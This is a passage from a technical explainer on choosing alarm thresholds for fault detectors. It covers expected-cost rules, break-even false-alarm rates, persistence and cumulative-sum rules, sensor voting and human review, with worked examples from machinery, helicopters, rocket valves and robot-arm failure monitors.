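*From Data to Decision* (2025) uses the second form for failures in optical networks. This form works only if the detector's output is a reliable probability.

*M* counts only the extra cost of missing a fault rather than catching it in time. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes $500 for a false alarm, $5,000 for a fault caught in time and $25,000 for a missed one, and describes this as a 50-to-1 asymmetry. Since a caught fault also costs $5,000, a miss adds only $20,000, so the ratio to use in the rule is 40 to 1. An alarm is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 2.4%, compared with the 50% threshold that many classification programs use by default.

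Most detectors produce a score and not a probability, so the rule needs one more step. A reading multiplies the odds of a fault, which were *p* / (1 − *p*) beforehand, by its likelihood ratio. Putting this into the first form of the rule gives

raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*K* / *M*).

The evidence has to be stronger when faults are rare and when false alarms are expensive.

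The ROC curve gives the same answer. Lowering the threshold slightly reduces the expected cost by *pM* for each unit of detection rate gained and raises it by (1 − *p*)*K* for each unit of false-alarm rate added. The net effect is a lower expected cost as long as the curve's slope, the gain in detection rate divided by the rise in false-alarm rate, is greater than [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*K* / *M*). The slope falls as the threshold comes down, so the best operating point is where the slope equals this value. The two rules agree because the slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio of a score at that threshold.

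In the invented fleet, moving from point B to point A catches about 16 more faults a year and adds about 3,600 false alarms. Point A is better only if a miss costs more than about 220 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $500, that is about $110,000 per miss. At the benchmark's ratio of 40, point B is better.

Neither point is usually the best available. The rule gives a best threshold for each price:

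| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Detection rate | Faults missed a year | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.72 | 46% | 20 | 37 |
| 100 | 3.08 | 70% | 11 | 380 |
| 1,000 | 2.44 | 88% | 4 | 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 96% | 1 | 13,000 |

The first row is point B. Point A would be the best choice if a miss were about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. The crew that allowed one wasted inspection a day ended up with a threshold of 3.09, which implicitly treats a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold that makes the two error rates equal, about 1.8, is right only if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad.

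### When ignoring the detector is cheaper

A detector can also be worse than none. Compared with waiting for machines to break, it saves *pDM* per decision by catching faults, where *D* is the detection rate, and wastes (1 − *p*)*FK* on false alarms, where *F* is the false-alarm rate. The two amounts are equal at the break-even false-alarm rate:

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *D* × (*M* / *K*).

Above the break-even false-alarm rate, acting on the alarms costs more than ignoring them. At point A, if a missed fault costs as much as 40 false alarms, the break-even rate is 0.36% per machine-day. The actual rate is 1%, so the crew would save money by switching the detector off. Catching every fault would raise the break-even rate only to 0.4%.

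Drummond (2007) warns in *Changing Failure Rates, Changing Costs* that a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate may not be good enough if failures are rare. In the invented fleet, such a detector would be worth using only if one missed fault were worse than about 530 false alarms.

Drummond compares maintenance policies on a graph called a cost curve. The horizontal axis combines the probability of a failure with its cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the expected cost. The policy of waiting for parts to break appears as a line rising from the bottom left corner, and the policy of replacing them at every opportunity appears as a line falling to the bottom right corner. The two lines cross in the middle, and a detector is useful only where its own line runs below both. With a fixed threshold, that line runs straight from the false-alarm rate on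 the left edge to the miss rate on the right edge.

Drummond simulated engines whose exhaust temperature rises as they approach failure, and had a simple program learn the temperature at which to replace a part. The program mostly did better than replacing parts on a schedule. When failures were very common, replacing the part at every opportunity was cheaper than using the program. As failures became rarer, the program's advantage over waiting for a breakdown shrank until the two were indistinguishable. Drummond concludes that developers should show a benefit over existing policies across a reasonable range of costs and failure rates.

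### Break-even rates for robot monitors

A false alarm is sometimes worse than a miss, although safety engineers usually assume the opposite. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated break-even rates for monitors that predict when a robot arm will fail at a task. They simulated arms controlled by two neural networks, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attempt, called an episode, failed if the arm had not finished the task after 220 time steps.

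In the main analysis, an alarm made the robot abandon the attempt, reset and start again. The unit of cost was one reset, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues priced time so that a typical successful episode cost 0.1 resets. Their break-even false-alarm rate, per successful episode, is

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c* × (*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*), where Δ = 1 + *c* × (*u* − *S*).

The table defines the symbols and gives their values for a monitor that counts how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks.

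| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of episodes that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| *d* | Share of failures that raise an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| *c* | Cost of one time step, in resets | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| *T* | Length of a failed episode, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| *t* | Average step of the alarm in a failed episode | 133 | 129 |
| *u* | Average step of a false alarm | 62 | 63 |
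| *S* | Average length the falsely stopped episodes would have had | 116 | 129 |
| *C* | Expected cost of completing the task if alarms never stop the robot | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| | **Break-even false-alarm rate** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
| | **Measured false-alarm rate** | **7.25%** | **7.04%** |

The numerator of the formula is the saving from detected failures. A failing episode ends in a reset anyway, so an alarm saves only the time the arm would have wasted before then. For OpenVLA-OFT that is 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. The denominator is the loss from a false alarm. The robot has to reset and redo the whole task, but it skips the rest of the abandoned attempt, so the net loss is about 1.24 resets. A false alarm therefore loses about 14 times as much as a correct alarm saves.

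Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on validation data. The rate on new episodes was about 7%, but even 5% would have been far above the break-even rate. For OpenVLA-OFT, acting on the alarms raised the cost of each completed task by 0.084 resets, or 28%, compared with ignoring them. The 95% interval for this increase is wide, from 0.029 to 0.139, but entirely above zero.

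Even a perfect detector, which raises an alarm at the first step of every failing episode, would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. Within these ranges, the limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted episodes would have lasted. Staying below the limit isn't enough for a real monitor. One that measured how much π0.5's repeated choices of movement disagreed had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and using it still appeared slightly worse than ignoring it. Another, which used OpenVLA-OFT's internal signals, was good at ranking failures above successes, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5% against a target of 5%, and it added about half a reset per task.

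Choosing thresholds to minimize cost did not make the monitors clearly better than doing nothing. For five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on new data. Only one combination appeared to reduce cost, and the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but cost did not favour them over doing nothing in any of 15. One reason for this difference is that every failure was a timeout, so episode length alone identified the failures perfectly. When the test counted only the early part of each episode, one monitor's ROC area fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

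Two changes improved the result. The first was to have an alarm trigger a short scripted manoeuvre, in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and pulled back before trying again. This cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, though no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the main tests. The second was a higher failure rate, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues produced by disturbing the arm's movements. The monitor that used internal signals then lowered the cost in three of six tests. The largest reduction, 0.043 resets per task, came when 34% of episodes failed.

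The value placed on time made little difference. Valuing a typical successful episode at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets changed the first monitor's added cost only from 0.087 to 0.055. The assumption that a failure only wastes time matters much more, because a real arm can drop or break things. This study ran entirely in simulation, with costs its team had chosen. If each undetected failure also did damage worth one reset, and an alarm prevented it, the break-even rate for OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the same monitor, with its 7.25% false-alarm rate, would be worth using.

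*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Intervening rescues some runs that would have failed and disrupts some that would have succeeded. It raises the overall success rate only if the failure rate without intervention exceeds the disruption rate divided by the sum of the disruption and rescue rates. In a pilot with 50 household tasks in a text-based simulation, interventions disrupted about 56% of the good runs and rescued 12% of the bad ones, so they could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. The actual failure rate was about 89%, which is above that threshold.

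### Different prices, different thresholds

The cost ratio can also determine which of two detectors is better. Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, trained several networks on one type of bearing and tested them on another type whose faults they had not seen. Their network caught 71% of faulty windows of vibration data, and almost none of its alarms were false. The strongest competitor caught 74%, but 8% of its alarms were false. The usual combined score, F1, was almost the same for both, at 0.83 and 0.82.

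Wang and colleagues then calculated the cost of errors per faulty window. Their network had a lower cost than the strongest competitor if a false alarm cost more than 0.52 times as much as a missed window, and a lower cost than another competitor if that ratio was above 0.34. These results don't necessarily favour the competitors, even though a missed fault usually costs much more than a false alarm, because a window lasted only a twentieth of a second and missing one is a much smaller loss than missing a fault.

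The base rate matters even more here. About two thirds of the test windows were faulty, a much larger share than on a working machine. If only 1 window in 10,000 were faulty and both networks kept their error rates, the competitor would raise about 20,000 times as many false alarms per faulty window as it did in the test. It would then be cheaper only if a missed window cost as much as nearly 40,000 false alarms.

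Koops shows how much the best operating point for a single detector can depend on costs. The calculation covers turbine-blade failures over about 62,500 flight hours, during which roughly a quarter of engines would have one at the assumed failure rate. If every false alarm meant removing the engine and grounding the aircraft, the best point had a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 16% per engine. If a $200 inspection could settle a false alarm, those rates rose to practically 100% and 73%. Across six sets of assumptions, the best false-alarm rate ranged from 15% to 73%. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers, which matters most when no person reviews it.

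The best operating point also changes as a part ages, because older parts fail more often. Freeman and colleagues chose a separate point for each of the 26 maintenance checks in a compressor's life, one every 1,500 flight hours. Under their model of ageing, a compressor's chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours is less than 2% at its first check and about 13% at its tenth. If a needless repair costs $10,000 and a miss costs an extra $15,000, the expected-cost rule requires a likelihood ratio of about 37 for an alarm at the first check and 4.5 at the tenth. These figures slightly understate the evidence needed, because replacing a sound compressor also wastes its remaining life.

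Freeman and colleagues accounted for the wasted life by minimizing total cost per flight hour. The best plan was to ignore the detector at the first three checks and act on it more and more readily after that.

| Policy | Cost per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Repair only after failure | $1.88 |
| Replace at a fixed age | $1.80 |
| Detector with one threshold | $1.73 |
| Detector with a threshold for each check | $1.62 |
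| Perfect detector | $1.16 |

The repair costs and failure times came from airline records, but the detector's ROC curve was made up, so the savings are only illustrative. *Threshold Selection for Classification Models in Prognostics* adjusts the threshold for each observation. The study examined the mistakes of a model that predicts exhaust-gas sensor failures in diesel engines, then trained a second model to set the threshold. Both false alarms and missed faults fell. Moving a single threshold can't achieve this, but varying it from case to case adds information, which has the same effect as a better score.

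### Deaths and rare disasters

The main objection to the expected-cost rule is that some losses have no credible price. Many people refuse to put a value on a death. A fleet that has never had a disaster has no record from which to estimate the probability or cost of one. An operator can spread 3,650 wasted inspections over a year but may not survive one crash, and averaging the costs hides this difference. The people who save money on inspections are also often not the people who would be hurt in a crash.

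The aircraft and maintenance studies largely stay within this limit. Freeman and colleagues cover only failures that are not critical to safety, and they still want airlines to assess the risks before using their method, since more frequent repairs could affect safety. Drummond recommends waiting for a part to break only where there is no safety issue.

When the costs are hard to estimate, one option is to set a minimum detection rate and then find the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. Pollock and Alden (1995), in *Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics*, take a related approach for production machines because they consider the costs "difficult (if not impossible) to obtain". Their rule updates the probability that the machine has failed after each observation and stops the machine for a check when that probability reaches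 a limit. If the chance of failure is constant over time, such a limit gives the shortest delay in detecting failures for any given rate of false alarms. It also gives the lowest total cost, if the costs are known. Managers can therefore plot the achievable combinations of delay and false alarm rate and choose one without estimating the costs.

Choosing a detection target implies a cost for each missed fault. Requiring the invented detector to catch 99% of faults puts its threshold at 1.28, where the likelihood ratio is only 0.15. By the expected-cost rule, that threshold is best if a miss is about 67,000 times as costly as a false alarm. If each false alarm leads to a $500 inspection, a missed fault would have to cost about $33 million. That may be reasonable for a fault that could kill several people, but not for one that would only stop a pump. Working out the implied cost is a useful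 check on a target that someone has picked because it sounds safe.

The other reply is to vary the costs and see whether the decision changes. Choosing between points A and B requires only a judgement about whether a miss is worse than 220 false alarms, not an exact cost for each. The best threshold also changes slowly as the costs change. In the invented fleet, a tenfold change in the cost of a miss shifts it by 0.64 standard deviations.

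Misjudging the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm can still be expensive. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms and the managers assume 100, the fleet's total cost is about 60% higher than it needs to be. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms and they assume 1,000, the total is roughly twice what it needs to be.

Sometimes changing the threshold hardly changes the total cost. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) simulates lighting that crews replace when the estimated risk of failure passes a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.1% to 13% cut the cost of needless replacements by almost half, from 486 to 248. But the cost of justified replacements rose from 27 to 222, and downtime added 8, so the total fell by only 7%. An operator here can use a rough estimate of what a miss costs. In the invented fleet,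 however, if plausible estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 times the cost of a false alarm, the best threshold would range from 3.27 to 2.00 and the number of false alarms from about 200 a year to more than 8,000, so the operator would need a closer estimate.

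## Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm

Waiting for more readings can reduce both false alarms and missed faults, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. A healthy machine that scores high by chance today will probably score normally tomorrow, while a damaged one will probably score high again. Several readings therefore separate healthy machines from damaged ones better than one does, but waiting for them delays the alarm.

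### Two readings out of three

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several readings exceed the threshold. At point A in the invented fleet, the threshold of 2.33 gives a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per machine-day. Suppose each fault lasts at least three days, so the detector scores it at least three times. Suppose also that an alarm requires two of the last three daily scores to exceed 2.33.

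Write *r* for the chance that one reading exceeds the threshold. If the errors are independent, meaning that a wrong reading today makes a wrong reading tomorrow no more likely, the chance that at least two of three readings exceed it is

3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³.

The first term covers the three ways of getting exactly two high readings, and the second covers all three readings being high. For a healthy machine, *r* is 0.01 and the result is 0.0003. For a faulty one, *r* is 0.9 and the result is 0.97. The table compares this rule with similar rules.

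| Rule | Detection rate, within three days | False-alarm rate, per three readings |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Two of three | 97% | 0.03% |
| All three | 73% | 0.0001% |

Over a year, the two-out-of-three rule would produce about 73 separate false alarms instead of 3,650 and would catch all but one of the 36 or 37 faults. About a third of its alarms would be real, the same share as at point B, which catches only 17 faults. The rule would catch 81% of faults on their second day and another 16% on the third.

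Averaging the readings takes into account how high each one is, which counting high readings does not. The average of three independent readings has 58% of the noise of a single reading, so the gap between healthy and faulty machines grows from 3.61 standard deviations to 6.25. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.03%, the average would catch 99.8% of faults. It would also meet the managers' target of 99% detection with 0.1% false alarms, which requires a gap of 5.42 standard deviations. However, one corrupted reading of 1,000 pushes the average over the threshold, while a persistence rule counts it as only one high reading.

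Many persistence rules require the high readings to be consecutive. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes one for slugs, the surges of liquid that form in pipes carrying oil and gas together. A counter goes up by one each time the detector reports a slug and resets to zero when it doesn't. With a reading every five minutes, the suggested starting point is to alert after two to four positive readings in a row, or 5 to 15 minutes after the first. The system can also suppress new alerts for a set period after each one, so that a score hovering near the threshold doesn't trigger repeated alerts.

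### Errors that repeat

Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, give the general formula for requiring consecutive high readings. If an alarm requires *K* high readings in a row, a false-alarm rate of α per reading falls to about α to the power *K*, and the alarm comes at least *K* − 1 readings later. In their simulation, a detector checks ten times a second whether each robot in a team is progressing through its task as expected. A robot becomes "suspect" after a short run of abnormal readings, and the scheduler then prefers other robots where it can. The robot is classed as faulty only after a longer run.

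Requiring three high readings in a row would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million, but only if the errors are roughly independent, and a miscalibrated sensor reads high every day. Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 has such a sensor, and the rest of point A's false alarms are still random, so the total is still 1%. The two-out-of-three rule then has a false-alarm rate of 0.12% instead of 0.03%. Waiting longer can't bring it below 0.1%, because the miscalibrated sensors keep reading high.

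A detector can also miss the same fault repeatedly. If half of point A's misses come from a type of fault that doesn't affect the score, the two-out-of-three rule catches 94% of faults instead of 97%. Readings taken close together are especially likely to share errors, as in the clusters of false windows in the power-line study. Spacing them further apart makes them more independent but lengthens the wait.

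### Cumulative sums

A fault that raises the score only slightly may take weeks to produce two readings above the threshold within three days. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, adds up small excesses that a threshold would ignore. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference value, usually halfway between the healthy average and the average for the smallest fault worth catching.
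2. Subtract the reference value from each new reading and add the result to a running sum.
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum passes a limit.

Without the reset, a long healthy period would build up a large negative total, which a later fault would first have to cancel out.

In an invented example, a fault raises a machine's average score by one standard deviation. The reference value is 0.5 and the limit is 5.

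| Day | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 (alarm) |

No single score reached 2.33, so point A's threshold would have missed this fault on all eight days.

If healthy and faulty readings follow bell curves of equal width, a reading's excess over the halfway point is proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the sum measures all the evidence since the fault's most likely starting point. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that a slightly modified version of this method has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given frequency of false alarms, provided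 the readings are independent and both distributions are known. A threshold on single readings is the best method only for catching a fault on the first faulty reading.

According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a reference value of 0.5 and a limit of 5 give on average one false alarm per 465 healthy readings when the method watches for shifts in both directions. A fault that shifts readings by one standard deviation adds about 0.5 to the sum per reading, so detection takes roughly ten readings. A single-reading threshold with the same false alarm rate would be 3.07 standard deviations and would take about 52 readings on average to catch the same fault.

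One false alarm per 465 readings is still about two a day in a fleet of 1,000 machines, so the limit would have to be higher. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm that grows exponentially with the limit. The detection delay grows much more slowly. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), it is proportional to the logarithm of the time between false alarms, and it rises less steeply when healthy and faulty readings are very different. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 readings to the delay for a one-standard-deviation fault, but only about a third of a reading for the fleet's usual fault of 3.61 standard deviations.

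Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which begins at reading 500 and is too small to see on a plot. With a limit of 2, the alarm came 60 readings after the shift began. A limit of 1 would have caught the shift sooner, but it produced a false alarm at reading 112. Sixty readings take two months if the sensor reports daily and one second if it reports 60 times a second.

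Even if false alarms are 465 readings apart on average, the chance of at least one in the first month (30 readings) is roughly 6%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes two stricter ways to limit false alarms. One caps the probability of any false alarm within a chosen period, and the other caps it over the whole life of the monitor. Both suit a detector for which a single false alarm would do serious harm.

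### Rocket-engine valves

In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) used a cumulative sum to detect faults in the electrically driven valves of a rocket engine, using simulated data. Every 10 milliseconds, a trained model estimated the probability of a fault from the last tenth of a second of 14 signals. The detector added up the excess of this probability over 0.75 and raised an alarm when the sum passed 4. Basora and colleagues chose these settings to keep false alarms to about 5% of healthy runs, because they considered a false alarm more serious than a missed fault.

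On the development test data, the detector missed 31% of faulty runs and raised false alarms on 3% of healthy ones. On a separate final set, the figures were 34% and 6%. Raising the reference probability from 0.75 to 0.92 cut false alarms in the two sets from 21 to 1, but the miss rate rose from about 30% to 40%. Raising the limit on the sum also increased missed faults.

Waiting helped little with faults that looked like healthy operation. In the development tests, the detector typically caught a fault in the load on the valve within about a quarter of a second. A fault in the valve's inertia took 29 seconds on average to detect in the longest type of run, and one case took 70 seconds. Nineteen of the 21 false alarms came from the longest type of run, which gives the sum more time to reach the limit by chance.

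The 30% miss rate is also for relatively easy faults. Basora and colleagues dropped seven of the ten simulated fault types because these overlapped too much with healthy runs or with each other. The false alarms may have a simpler cause. Three quarters of the training windows were faulty, so the model's probabilities were too high on the final set, where only 15% were. Basora and colleagues calculate that a reference probability of 0.83 would correct for this, but they doubt that anyone could know the true share of faults in advance.

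### Trends in helicopter vibration

A cumulative sum needs a known healthy average, but vibration levels differ from one helicopter to the next. Trend detection instead compares each part with its own recent readings, as railways do to find wheel bearings that keep getting hotter.

Wade, Pipe and Krick compared this approach with fixed thresholds on vibration data from 29 US Army Apache helicopters in *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Autotrend Evaluation Report* (2011). Humaware's software calculates a moving threshold from each part's latest readings and raises an alert when enough readings in a short run exceed it. It also checks for sustained slopes in the readings.

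A persistence rule lets engineers lower a threshold while keeping false alarms rare. The team started with a moving threshold that 3% of readings should exceed, and required 5 high readings out of 7. If readings were independent, a healthy part would meet that condition in about 1 of every 2 million sets of seven. To catch smaller changes, the team lowered the threshold so that 7% of readings should exceed it. Keeping 5 out of 7 would have raised the chance to 1 in 32,000, well above their target of 1 in 100,000, so they required 6 out of 7, which gives about 1 in 1.3 million.

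| | Fixed thresholds | Trend software, unresolved events counted as real | Trend software, unresolved events counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detections | 9 | 37 | 33 |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Missed faults | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The Army supplied 20 known events, but the project team excluded 11 because the part had triggered an alert from the day it was installed or had too few readings. The software found 28 more events. The team, which included the software's developer, checked these against the Army's records of component removals and repairs and confirmed 24. Nobody could settle the other four, so Wade and colleagues counted them both ways.

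This comparison may make the software look better than it is. It included only faults that at least one of the two methods had found, so faults that both missed were not counted. Wade and colleagues call the software's zero misses "idealistic". They also tuned the settings on the same data they used for scoring. The fixed thresholds were a weak baseline, because the Army had set them high to limit false alarms and had set none for some gears. Their 27 misses also seem to include the four unresolved events, since the subtotals add up to 23.

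An Army engineering directorate then ran its own test with additional data, starting from the settings the team had tuned. The software caught all 10 known failures, including one that the fixed thresholds missed. It flagged 35 events, of which 22 matched maintenance records, 1 was false and 12 remained unexplained, so between 3% and 37% of the flagged events could have been false. The true share is probably nearer the lower end, because many of the unexplained alerts involved parts that the records don't cover. The slope test didn't work on the directorate's computer, so this check covered only the moving threshold.

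In the main evaluation, the software's moving-threshold alerts came 27 days earlier on average than the fixed-threshold alerts, and its slope alerts came 15 days earlier. The lower threshold more than made up for the time spent waiting for several high readings. The software can't detect a fault that was present when mechanics installed the part, because the readings never change. Wade and colleagues recommend keeping the fixed thresholds for serious alerts and using the moving ones for early warnings. They also found that false alarms tended to occur where many data points appeared to be repeated, which is another case of errors that aren't independent.

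### Checking an alarm against other evidence

Extra evidence can also come from data already recorded. In *A Time-Frequency Analysis Based Filtering Policy for False Alarm Removal*, Leoni, Palman and Tanelli check each alarm against a raw vibration recording stored on the helicopter. The onboard system reduces vibration to a few index numbers and overwrites the raw recordings about every 15 minutes, but the last set before landing survives. Engineers already inspect these recordings by hand after an alarm. Their filter automates this inspection by measuring how much the recording behind an alarm differs from healthy recordings for the same sensor and part.

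Leoni and colleagues tested the filter on two AW169 helicopters, each of which had one real fault between 2015 and 2018. They report that it removed every false alarm and kept both faults. The false alarms scored no higher than 0.34, while the real faults scored 3.83 and 4.36 on the day mechanics found them. However, their stated rule keeps any alarm that scores above 0, which would have let some false alarms through. Any limit between 0.34 and 3.83 would have worked, but two faults are too few to show where it should be.

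The filter also works only when there is a recording, and an alarm without one remains in place. There were only 9% as many recordings as index readings for one helicopter and 23% as many for the other. Because the recordings and index readings come from the same accelerometer, a defective sensor could corrupt both.

### Voting among sensors

Several sensors that measure the same thing at the same time can provide the extra evidence without delay. Three independent sensors at point A, with an alarm when two agree, would give the same 97% detection and 0.03% false alarms on the first day.

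Industrial plants use this approach for automatic shutdowns. The *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a trade magazine for oil refiners, compares four voting arrangements. Each channel in its example has one false trip (a shutdown when nothing is wrong) per 100 years and a 1% chance of failing when the plant needs it.

| Arrangement | False trips a year | Probability of failing on demand |
|---|---|---|
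| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.02 | 0.00013 |
| Two out of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can shut the plant down, so a real emergency goes unnoticed only if both fail, but a false signal from either causes a false trip. Two-out-of-three voting has nearly 70 times fewer false trips than one-out-of-two but is about 3 times as likely to fail on demand. According to PTQ, it does better than a single channel on both measures but is not the best on either.

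By the expected-cost rule, one-out-of-two is better for a plant that needs a shutdown once a year if a failed shutdown costs more than about 74 false trips. For a plant that needs one only every ten years, the figure is about 740. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that the international standard IEC 61511 requires a specified false-trip rate for each automatic safety function, but that many safety engineers focus on failures on demand and don't know much about false-trip rates.

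PTQ's formulas are simplified for illustration and assume that channels fail independently. If 5% of dangerous failures disabled every channel at once, for example because one technician miscalibrated them all, the probability of failing on demand would rise to about 0.0006 for one-out-of-two and 0.0009 for two-out-of-three. Shared failures would then account for most of the one-out-of-two figure, and a third channel of the same kind would do little to reduce them. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, models these common-cause failures and counts lost production as well as lost safety.

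### How much time the fault allows

A correct alarm has no value if it comes too late. Simon therefore evaluates engine detectors against a maximum acceptable delay, which may be milliseconds or months, and gives no credit for later detections. In Simon's simulated jet engines, the best amount of smoothing depended on the time available. Detection worked best without smoothing when there was only one reading after the fault, and with the heaviest smoothing when there were eleven.

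Predicting the next readings can recover some of the time lost by waiting for more evidence. In *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes*, Martin (2010) uses a critical level at which damage may begin. The alarm goes off when the estimated probability of crossing that level within a chosen number of steps is high enough. For a given detection rate, this gives the fewest false alarms if the model of how the readings change over time is right.

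In the invented fleet, the best rule depends on how many daily readings the detector gets before the machine fails. The last column of this table shows the two-out-of-three rule with a second, higher threshold for single readings.

| | One reading above 2.33 | Two of three above 2.33 | Two of three above 2.33, or one above 3.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught in time, 1 reading before failure | 90% | almost none | 46% |
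| Faults caught in time, 2 readings before failure | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Faults caught in time, 3 readings before failure | 99.9% | 97% | 99% |
| False alarms a year | 3,650 | about 73 | about 110 |

The combined rule detects nearly as many slow faults as the single threshold, with about 3% as many false alarms. It catches fewer than half of the faults that destroy the machine before a second reading. Catching more of those requires more frequent readings, extra sensors, a better score, or a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

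## How people respond to an advisory alarm

An advisory alarm relies on a person to notice it, look at the machine and decide whether it needs work. That person also makes mistakes, so the error rates that matter to the fleet are those of the detector and the person combined.

### Two detectors in series

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories in which an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who examines the data and confirms or rejects the alert. They treated the operator as a second detector with its own detection and false-alarm rates.

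Suppose the fleet's inspector looks at a machine only after an alarm. A fault then gets repaired only if the detector and the inspector both catch it, and a sound machine gets a needless repair only if both are wrong. Write *D* and *F* for the detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate, *h* for the share of real faults that the inspector confirms, and *w* for the share of sound machines that the inspector wrongly condemns. If their errors are independent,

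joint detection rate = *D* × *h*

joint false-alarm rate = *F* × *w*.

At point A, with an inspector who confirms 95% of real faults and mistakenly judges 5% of sound machines faulty, the joint detection rate is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The joint false-alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05% per machine-day. In a year the crew repairs about 31 of the 36.5 faults and makes about 180 needless repairs, compared with 3,650 if every alarm led straight to a repair. About 15% of the crew's repairs fix a real fault.

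The crew misses about five faults a year. The inspector wrongly dismisses one or two of them, and the other four never raise an alarm. Even a perfect inspector who looks only when alerted would miss those four.

Recovering them means looking at silent machines too. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of how people use diagnostic aids, gives the general formulas. The inspector's rates may differ after an alarm (*h*₁ and *w*₁) and after silence (*h*₀ and *w*₀):

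joint detection rate = *Dh*₁ + (1 − *D*)*h*₀

joint false-alarm rate = *Fw*₁ + (1 − *F*)*w*₀.

If the inspector applied the same standard every day to every machine whose alarm had not sounded, the crew would catch three or four more faults a year but make about 18,000 more needless repairs. A sensible inspector would require stronger evidence before judging such a machine faulty, but would then catch fewer of the faults the alarm missed.

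As with repeated readings, the inspector's errors may not be independent of the alarm's, and Sorkin and Woods allowed for this. If the inspector studied the same vibration trace that set off the alarm, and therefore accepted 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, the crew would make about 730 needless repairs a year.

### The best threshold for the pair

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the monitor alone the best balance of errors. Sorkin and Woods showed that the best threshold for the monitor and operator together is different and depends on the operator's workload.

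Under the expected-cost rule, the best threshold is lower when an inspector checks each alarm before any repair. Suppose a needless repair costs $5,000 and a missed fault costs an extra $200,000, which is 40 times as much. If every alarm led to a repair, the best threshold would be 3.33. With a $100 inspection first, a false alarm costs $350 on average ($100 for the inspection plus a 5% chance of a $5,000 repair). An alarm on a real fault saves slightly less than before, because the inspector dismisses 5% of real faults. Missing a fault is then about 540 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and the best threshold falls to 2.61.

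| | Detector alone, threshold 3.33 | With inspector, threshold 3.33 | With inspector, threshold 2.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | none | 180 | 1,670 |
| Faults repaired in time | 22 | 21 | 29 |
| Needless repairs a year | 156 | 8 | 82 |
| Cost of errors and inspections | $3.6 million | $3.1 million | $2.0 million |

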